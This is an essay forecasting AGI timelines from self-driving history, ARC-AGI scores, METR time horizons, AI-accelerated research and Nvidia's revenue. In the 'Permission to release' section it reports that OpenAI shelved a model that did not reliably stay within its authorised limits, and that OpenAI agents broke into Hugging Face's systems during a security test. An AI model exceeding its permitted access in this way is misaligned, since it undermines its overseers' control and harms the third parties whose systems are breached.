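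Driverless cars still have trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an immediate threat to public safety because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market, which it had already done for more than two months earlier in the year. Its cars are now an ordinary way to cross parts of several cities, but a car that can drive wherever a person can is still some way off.

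Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, does not publish Waymo's revenue. At a hypothetical average fare of $20, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. Alphabet and other investors put about thirty times as much, $16 billion, into Waymo in February 2026 alone.

### Whether driver assistance helped

Waymo carried the public without a driver almost five years before Tesla's first paid taxi rides, which still had an employee on board. Tesla's far larger income from customers did not put it ahead.

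Driver assistance can be a good product while it still makes many mistakes, because the driver corrects them. Suppose a driver has to correct a mistake once every 100 miles, and one in ten of those mistakes would otherwise have caused a crash. Without the driver, the system would crash once every 1,000 miles. American drivers have about 6 million police-reported crashes a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one every 530,000 miles. The system would need to become about 500 times more reliable to match them.

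Customers may pay very little for most of that improvement. A driver who has to watch the road gains some comfort if the car needs help every 1,000 miles instead of every 100, but still can't read or sleep. Driver assistance earns money step by step, while driverless travel has a threshold, and revenue from assistance can level off long before the technology reaches it.

Selling to car owners also limited the hardware Tesla could use. Waymo could fit expensive laser sensors because its taxis earn fares all day. Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap enough to put in every car it sells. This has given Tesla driving data from millions of cars, and if cameras prove good enough, it could expand much faster than Waymo. Commercial pressure may therefore have led Tesla to a slower route that eventually reaches more people, or to one that never fully works.

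Sales did protect Tesla from losing its funding. Argo AI closed when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended its taxi service in 2024. Waymo survived similar delays because Alphabet could keep funding it from advertising profits. As in the eight-stage model, developers without sales were the most vulnerable when something went wrong, but Waymo, which finished first, also had no sales.

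### Chollet's off-ramp

Tesla still meant its cameras to lead to a driverless car. A more serious possibility is that profitable products draw effort away from the goal altogether. In June 2024, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a version of this criticism of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years".

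Chollet gave two reasons: OpenAI's example had prompted the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. He called the models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. A commentary in New Savanna, *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), blames "mistaken business imperatives", but Chollet did not blame profit as such.

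Chollet argued that language models store and apply an enormous number of patterns but cannot work out what to do when none fits. In 2019 he had designed a test for this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people scored about 85 percent. The best entry in June 2024 scored 35 percent, using a small model that kept learning from each puzzle it was given. Without that extra learning, the approach scored 1 or 2 percent. Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year.

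OpenAI's o3 did so in six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7 percent within the test's normal cost limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, then released harder tests, and language model companies quickly raised their scores on those too.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
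| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (GPT-4.5, 2025) | 77% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (best model at release, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Chollet was right about what the models of 2024 lacked. ARC Prize judged that enlarging GPT-4 could not have produced o3's score, and that o3 was doing something new. It probably tries many lines of reasoning and searches for one that works, much like the combination of stored patterns and deeper search that Chollet had recommended in the interview with Patel. But the new idea came from a company that made its money from language models, and it used a language model as its main component, which makes it hard to call language models an off-ramp.

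The o3 result has weaknesses. OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the public practice puzzles, and the higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* also reports that o3 barely reached 1 to 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple video games that come without instructions. At its release, Chollet said that because models relied on memory, they were lost in games they had never seen. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* reports that he also said even a near-perfect score would not show human-level ability. The games take minutes to learn, and their worlds are far simpler than the real one.

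The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from running the same model with different software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies, but it is still far above the score of less than 1 percent six months earlier. With OpenAI's preferred software, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the people tested, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

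### How far the ARC scores answer him

High scores on the ARC tests may partly reflect effort aimed at these puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on its first test, and several large laboratories had begun internal projects. Narrow systems can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76 percent of one public set but about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

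This objection is weaker against Astra, which OpenAI also sells for programming, legal work and research. But ARC Prize still does not regard the score as proof of AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model a genuine advance and says the key question is how reliable its new abilities are outside such tests.

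Chollet's complaint about secrecy has held up better than his complaint about language models. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, and Marcus is disappointed that outsiders know so little about Astra. If researchers elsewhere can't learn from a company's best ideas, revenue may speed up that company's research while slowing the rest of the field.

His estimate of five to ten lost years can't be checked, because nobody knows what researchers would have found if they had spread their efforts more widely. Some neglected methods still have promise. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system without a neural network that scored 13 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural network, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest's leaderboard. That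 is impressive for the price but far below what the large companies have achieved.

### General models and narrow products

AI companies can fairly object that the comparison with expert systems is misleading. XCON's rules were useful only for configuring Digital's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models, and when they improve a model, their chatbots, coding tools and research assistants can all improve with it. A programmer's subscription therefore helps pay for abilities other than programming. This makes it much more plausible now than in the 1980s that revenue pays for progress towards AGI.

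Products can still compete with research for computing power, but companies sometimes give research priority. In 2026, OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video-making app. The company cited growing demand for computing and said the Sora researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, which could help robots. Fast Company Middle East suggests that the risk of copyright disputes may also have influenced the decision.

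The objection is weaker against the comparison with self-driving cars. Tesla's customers were also paying for software that the company meant to develop into the final product, and their driving supplied data for it. The target dates for self-driving still slipped, because people would buy driver assistance long before it was reliable enough to drive alone. AI could be in the same position. Programmers can test code by running it, so they may pay for a model that nobody would leave unsupervised for a month.

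Expert systems and Tesla show that having customers is not enough to keep target dates from slipping. But two cases can't show how often early revenue leads to the original goal, especially when both are famous for broken promises. Chips and solar panels also had early revenue, and they kept getting better and cheaper. The two cases also don't show that technologies with customers face delays as long as fusion's. Google's 2012 forecast for self-driving cars was about three years too early, though the first driverless service covered only some suburbs of Phoenix.

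## Whether AI has thresholds of its own

Better chatbots and coding tools bring AGI closer only if a continuous path leads from them to it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, thought that researchers kept assuming such a path without evidence. Even if the path exists, AI could have thresholds in its reliability, in how much it can speed up its own development, and in whether its makers are willing or allowed to release it.

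### The first-step fallacy

*A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) takes the argument from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who worked on machine translation. By the 1950s programs could translate a few chosen sentences, and many researchers expected that larger dictionaries and more rules would let them translate the rest. Bar-Hillel's best-known counterexample was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box does not fit inside a writing pen to see that "pen" here means a child's playpen. A larger dictionary would not have given the programs that knowledge.

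On this argument, early success supports a forecast of final success only if there is separate reason to think that the remaining steps resemble the first. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Programs in the 1960s proved theorems and solved puzzles, but researchers had not planned for the problem of giving them common sense.

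This argument is about evidence and cannot show that a line of research will fail. Today's language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, so the obstacle he pointed to was not permanent. But they do so with neural networks, which owe little to the hand-written rules of the 1960s. Dreyfus was therefore wrong to doubt that machines could do this, but largely right that the method of his day would not succeed.

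### METR's time horizons

Researchers in the 1960s had no common scale for comparing one program with the next. The best-known attempt at one now is METR's time horizon, which measures a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. Then it runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve:

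chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.6 hours |
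| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's (2026) announcement of a larger task set. They predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The two Opus figures come from METR's data file, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

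The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Using the larger set of tasks, METR estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, an almost sevenfold rise each year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by December. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

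Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The 95 percent range was 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks and few long ones were left to test it on. METR had also guessed how long many of those long tasks would take people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same tasks.

METR also warns that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model takes, since models usually finish much faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human times are for newcomers to a project, who are slower than experienced employees. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and also when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

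A steady doubling also need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within that easier range. The rise since then was not, so it represents more progress than it appears to on the chart.

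Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has equal units, as degrees of temperature do. Without them, the shape of a curve can't show how much of the distance to AGI remains. The time horizon therefore answers only part of Dreyfus's objection. Models have moved without a visible break from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours. This is far better evidence of a continuous path than a few solved puzzles, but it covers only work that is easy to check.

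METR has begun to test other work, and its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential gains continued on some of these tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when models designed new tests of AI for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

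### Reliability over many steps

A model that succeeds half the time can help someone who checks its work. To do the work unchecked, it must be far more reliable, because small errors accumulate, as they do in a quantum computer without error correction. If each step of a job succeeds 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a 100-step job succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

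| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an AI model complete jobs about ten times as long. Correcting its own mistakes can have the same effect. A model that errs on 1 step in 100 but notices and fixes nine of every ten errors does as well as one that errs on 1 step in 1,000.

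The table also assumes that every step is equally risky, but METR's results contradict this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were random, it would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. A buyer who learns which tasks a model can do may be able to rely on it for those, even if its average success rate is low.

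METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, and it is much shorter. Metavert gives both figures.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon rose by less than half. The error ranges are wide enough that this difference could be chance. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. Extending the fitted curves to 99 percent gives less than a minute for both Opus models, but a few faulty tasks could badly distort that estimate, and METR thinks it would need many more very short tasks to measure the 99 percent horizon. METR expects horizons at high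 reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others.

The reliability a buyer needs depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a model saves an employee four hours when it succeeds, and nobody checks the result. If a mistake takes four hours to fix, using the model saves time on average once it succeeds on more than half of its tasks. The model has to succeed on more than 90 percent if a mistake takes 36 hours to fix, and on more than 99 percent if it takes 396 hours. Checking the results lowers the reliability needed, provided it is quicker than doing the work. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but a lawyer who has to reread every case that a model cites may save little time.

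Each kind of work therefore has its own reliability threshold, and AI reaches these thresholds at different times. It passed the threshold for programming early because code is easy to check, but it passes the one for driving very late because a single mistake can kill someone.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that real work is harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks completed by the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks needing four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

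High reliability was much harder to reach. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from these data that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, or about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that general capability scores would predict task lengths on METR's scale 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

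Part of that gap was expected, because METR's human times come from newcomers to a project, and an expert who knew it might be up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects a real difference between tidy tasks and messy ones, so Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's to what a company can delegate today. They are a weaker guide to how fast this will change, because he has only a few months of data from two companies.

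### AI research done by AI

AI research may have a point like ignition in fusion, beyond which it sustains itself. AI models already help researchers find cheaper ways to train the next models, which can then help more. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas, so the next one tends to take more work. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to chipmaking, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

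*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) puts the requirement in general terms. Each system must help to produce a successor that can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this has to continue from one system to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn a similar idea into a condition that researchers could measure. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing. In their model this happens if

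(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better methods) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency or computing power has come with a rise of about 6.5 points, so the last term is 6.5.

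Almost no data exist for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

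They put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Engineers at Anthropic had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and its score had risen by about 16 points over the same period. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

At 9 percent, each point gained leads to about 0.59 of another point (0.09 × 6.5), which leads to 0.34 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. Slightly above 15 percent, each point leads to at least one more, and the total grows without limit. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without passing the threshold, much as helium nuclei warm a plasma that has not ignited.

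The 9 percent estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overrated their own gains, which would make it too high. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

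More recently, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

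Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz treats the result as a sign that AI could soon take over its own development entirely, and argues that a simple extrapolation puts this less than a year away. He concedes that the publicly released models alone could be read as one sudden improvement with no lasting change of pace. The faster pace is clear only when unreleased models are included.

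Even a real doubling would not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold, because in the model a company at 9 percent per point would eventually progress about 2.4 times as fast as one whose AI gave no help. Testing the condition directly would mean holding staff and computing power constant, but Anthropic's spending on both has risen sharply. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding, because laboratories spend money on experiments, staff and running AI agents as well as on training runs.

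OpenAI's figures suggest that people are still needed for much of AI research. Its agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Even so, the median researcher in a survey would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

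The feedback may also stop early if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further progress on that stage can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. In a METR test reported by The Decoder, six models tried to speed up a small training program that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000. Their contributions were small. METR's staff saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

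The commercial feedback loop can help an AI company pass this threshold, because the company can use revenue to buy more chips for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the research loop, so their combined strength could exceed 1 even if neither loop does alone. They have not yet estimated the commercial loop's strength.

### Permission to release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

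OpenAI made that decision by its own standard, which it could change, whereas a regulator decides whether a new medicine can be sold. It changed its standard once before, in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse and then published it about nine months later. GPT-2 now looks harmless. Companies can also release a model in part. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, but restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

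A threshold of this kind can become harder to meet as the product improves. A weak model that ignores its instructions does little damage, but a strong one might break into a company's network, so a rate of disobedience that is acceptable in one model can be unacceptable in the next. Better performance, which normally attracts buyers, may therefore keep a product off the market.

Because customers move quickly to newer models, a long delay in releasing one could cost a laboratory much of its income. But the laboratory can still use a withheld model internally. The acceleration at Anthropic came from internal models that customers could not buy. A ban on sales alone would therefore stop the commercial loop but not the research loop, unless the company also stopped using the model.

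The whole industry may also come to share the standard, or governments may take it over. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Cunningham and colleagues also point to barriers outside the laboratories. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

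### Broad automation without a jump

Some economists of AI expect no single threshold to matter much. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, rather than from automating research. Research and development accounts for roughly 3.5 percent of American output, while wages and benefits account for more than half. On this view, AI earns money from each task it takes over, and its value can grow without a sudden breakthrough.

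The spread of abilities supports this. METR expects time horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so different tasks would pass their reliability thresholds years apart. The combined effect would look like a gradual rise, as in a market where every buyer has a different minimum requirement. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could speed up its own research without becoming much better at other work.

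So far, the wider economy offers little evidence on whether AI has thresholds. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These results fit a slow, broad rise, but they would also fit an economy shortly before a threshold.

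Automation will be gradual only if the remaining tasks are difficult for different reasons. If many of them need the same missing ability, their thresholds lie close together, and AI could earn money from the easy tasks for years without getting much closer to doing the rest. That ability could plausibly be judgement. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can mark the answers, which lets them train models on huge numbers of attempts. Nobody can mark a research direction or a business strategy that way, because the results may take years to appear.

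## Forecasting AI from its revenue

Because AI companies have customers, a forecaster can plot the industry's sales, extend the curve to the level that AGI would imply, and read off a date. Fusion electricity has no sales to plot. Fusion researchers can extend physical measurements such as the triple product, but those don't show when a plant will be cheap enough to sell power. Sales figures also come out every three months, so forecasters can quickly see when a forecast is wrong, whereas planners who thought in 1976 that a fusion plant might operate by 1990 could defend that date for years.

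A forecast that extends a sales curve needs a reason to expect the growth to continue. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would reach about $88 trillion in 2029, four-fifths of what the world now produces in a year. In 2030 it would be nine times current world output. Growth has to slow before then, so a forecast from revenue depends mostly on when it slows and by how much.

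### Erdil's three paths

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses revenue to estimate when AI will do all the jobs people can do from home. It starts with the wages people earn in these jobs. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and these jobs account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, which suggests about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

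He then chose to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Erdil thought other trends were worse guides. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and the share of American income that goes to workers is changing so slowly that extrapolating the trend would give a date a century or more away.

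For the quarter that ended in January 2025, the latest when Erdil wrote, Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion, or $157 billion a year. That would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considered three paths:

- **Steady growth.** If revenue keeps doubling about once a year, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years.
- **Linear growth.** Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion every quarter. At that rate it needs about 250 years.
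- **Slowing growth.** The growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the next six take about 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, for a total of 26.

Erdil thought the linear path was clearly too pessimistic and the slowing path the most plausible. His median estimate for full automation was about 20 years away, which matches the slowing path if the first doubling takes nine months. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at about 30 percent. He didn't think the exact rate of slowing mattered much, since almost any slowdown would push the date decades away.

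### Why he expected a slowdown

Erdil's main precedent was the internet. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. After the dot-com crash, growth became ten times slower, and revenue has since doubled at most twice, after inflation. A forecaster who had extended the curve in 1999 would have been badly wrong, although the internet was as useful as its supporters had hoped. The comparison is a good warning against extrapolating growth rates, but it covers only one industry, which Erdil picked because it had slowed.

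He also doubted that AI would speed up its own research enough to keep revenue growing at the same pace. He gave a tenfold speedup within a decade about a 10 percent chance, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. He expected AI to accelerate economic growth eventually, as companies reinvested their earnings from automation in more chips and factories. But this could start only after AI had taken over much of the economy, so it would not bring the date forward much.

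Finally, Erdil argued that the last jobs AI learned to do would need a great deal of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents did in 2025. Their advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to what human brains evolved to do. He therefore assumed that replacing all remote workers would take at least as much computing as their brains do.

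He put one brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, as much as four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second, around ten times the total for the brains of everyone alive. This agrees with his estimate from revenue, but published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so the agreement isn't very reassuring.

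### What happened next

Nvidia's later results can be used to test the three paths. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, six quarters after the starting point. Revenue in the next quarter was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table compares these results, in billions of dollars, with each path, including steady growth at both ends of Erdil's range.

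| Path from January 2025 | Years to $20 trillion | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $5 billion more each quarter | about 250 | 49 | 69 | 74 |
| Slowing by 30% per doubling | 26 | 56 | 100 | 113 |
| Steady, eight-year pace | 8 | 53 | 98 | 114 |
| Steady, doubling every year | 7 | 56 | 111 | 132 |
| **Actual revenue** | | **46.7** | **96.2** | **115.8** |

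Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was 56 percent higher than the linear forecast, and the amount it adds each quarter has risen from about $5 billion to almost $20 billion. The forecast that revenue would double every year was somewhat too high.

The results don't yet show whether revenue is on the slowing path or growing steadily at the eight-year pace, because the two paths have barely diverged. Revenue has gone through only about one and a half of the seven doublings, and Erdil's slowdown has most of its effect in the last three. Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings* reports that Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, between the slowing path's $128 billion and the eight-year path's $132 billion. A year later, the two paths will differ by about $50 billion a quarter.

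Nvidia reported revenue 62 percent higher than a year earlier in the quarter to October 2025, and 103 percent higher a year later. This counts against Erdil, because the growth rate should have fallen on his slowing path. The version of that path in the table slows in steps, at each doubling. If the growth rate fell smoothly instead, the path would give only $101 billion for the latest quarter, well below actual revenue.

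However, a test after two quarters would have favoured the linear path, the one that has since failed most clearly. Seven quarters is still a short period, and internet revenue grew quickly for a decade before it slowed. The data since January 2025 are good evidence that the slowdown Erdil saw in Nvidia's accounts was temporary, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

### What Nvidia's sales measure

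Nvidia's revenue is what companies spend on its chips, which can differ for years from what customers pay for AI. Erdil himself noted that companies had spent around $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, while the AI industry earned only tens of billions. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said, "We've entered the virtuous cycle of AI", but his evidence was demand for chips, some of which investors funded. A commercial feedback loop exists only to the extent that revenue from the AI companies' own customers pays for the chips.

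A forecast based on the AI companies' revenue instead would start lower and rise faster. Revenue of $30 billion a year would have to double more than nine times to reach $20 trillion, compared with seven times from Nvidia's starting point. But OpenAI's revenue grew about three and a half times in 2025, and at that pace nine doublings would take about five years.

Erdil also claimed that AI revenue per chip had stayed flat since ChatGPT's release, at roughly $10,000 a year for a standard chip of the time, and he expected no dramatic increase. Anthropic's accounts suggest he was too cautious. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from about $0.50 in the first half of 2025 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, though this isn't quite the same measure and covers only one company.

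The $20 trillion target is also uncertain. Erdil set it equal to the wages that AI would replace, but companies would switch to AI partly because it was cheaper. If competition forced AI companies to sell the work for a quarter of what people charge, full automation would bring in only $5 trillion, unless the lower price led buyers to order much more work. Revenue would reach that level two doublings earlier, which is two years on the path that doubles every year. On the slowing path, the last two doublings take more than 14 years, so the wait falls from 26 years to less than 12. Erdil was right that any slowdown makes the wait longer, but whether the wait lasts several decades also depends on the target.

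Some forecasters prefer a narrower target that AI could reach sooner. A comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update*, a forecast of when AI will automate coding, suggests watching whether revenue from AI coding tools is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. The AI Futures Project, which made the forecast, has since added revenue to its forecasting model. A narrow target is easier to test but shows less about the rest of the economy.

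### Todd's argument about 2030

On Erdil's slowing path, the slowdown is gradual. But Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AI progress would either produce something transformative by about 2030 or slow sharply soon afterwards.

Todd attributed AI progress to more computing power and better methods. The computing power used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and better methods had roughly tripled what each unit of computing could achieve every year. Together, they increased the effective computing power behind a new model about 12-fold a year. He thought both trends could continue until 2028, when a leading model might cost about $10 billion to train. Several companies could afford that, and AI revenue alone would soon cover it.

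Todd estimated that another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the annual profits of the largest technology companies, and that the one after it would cost trillions. Only governments, or AI companies already earning trillions, could spend that much.

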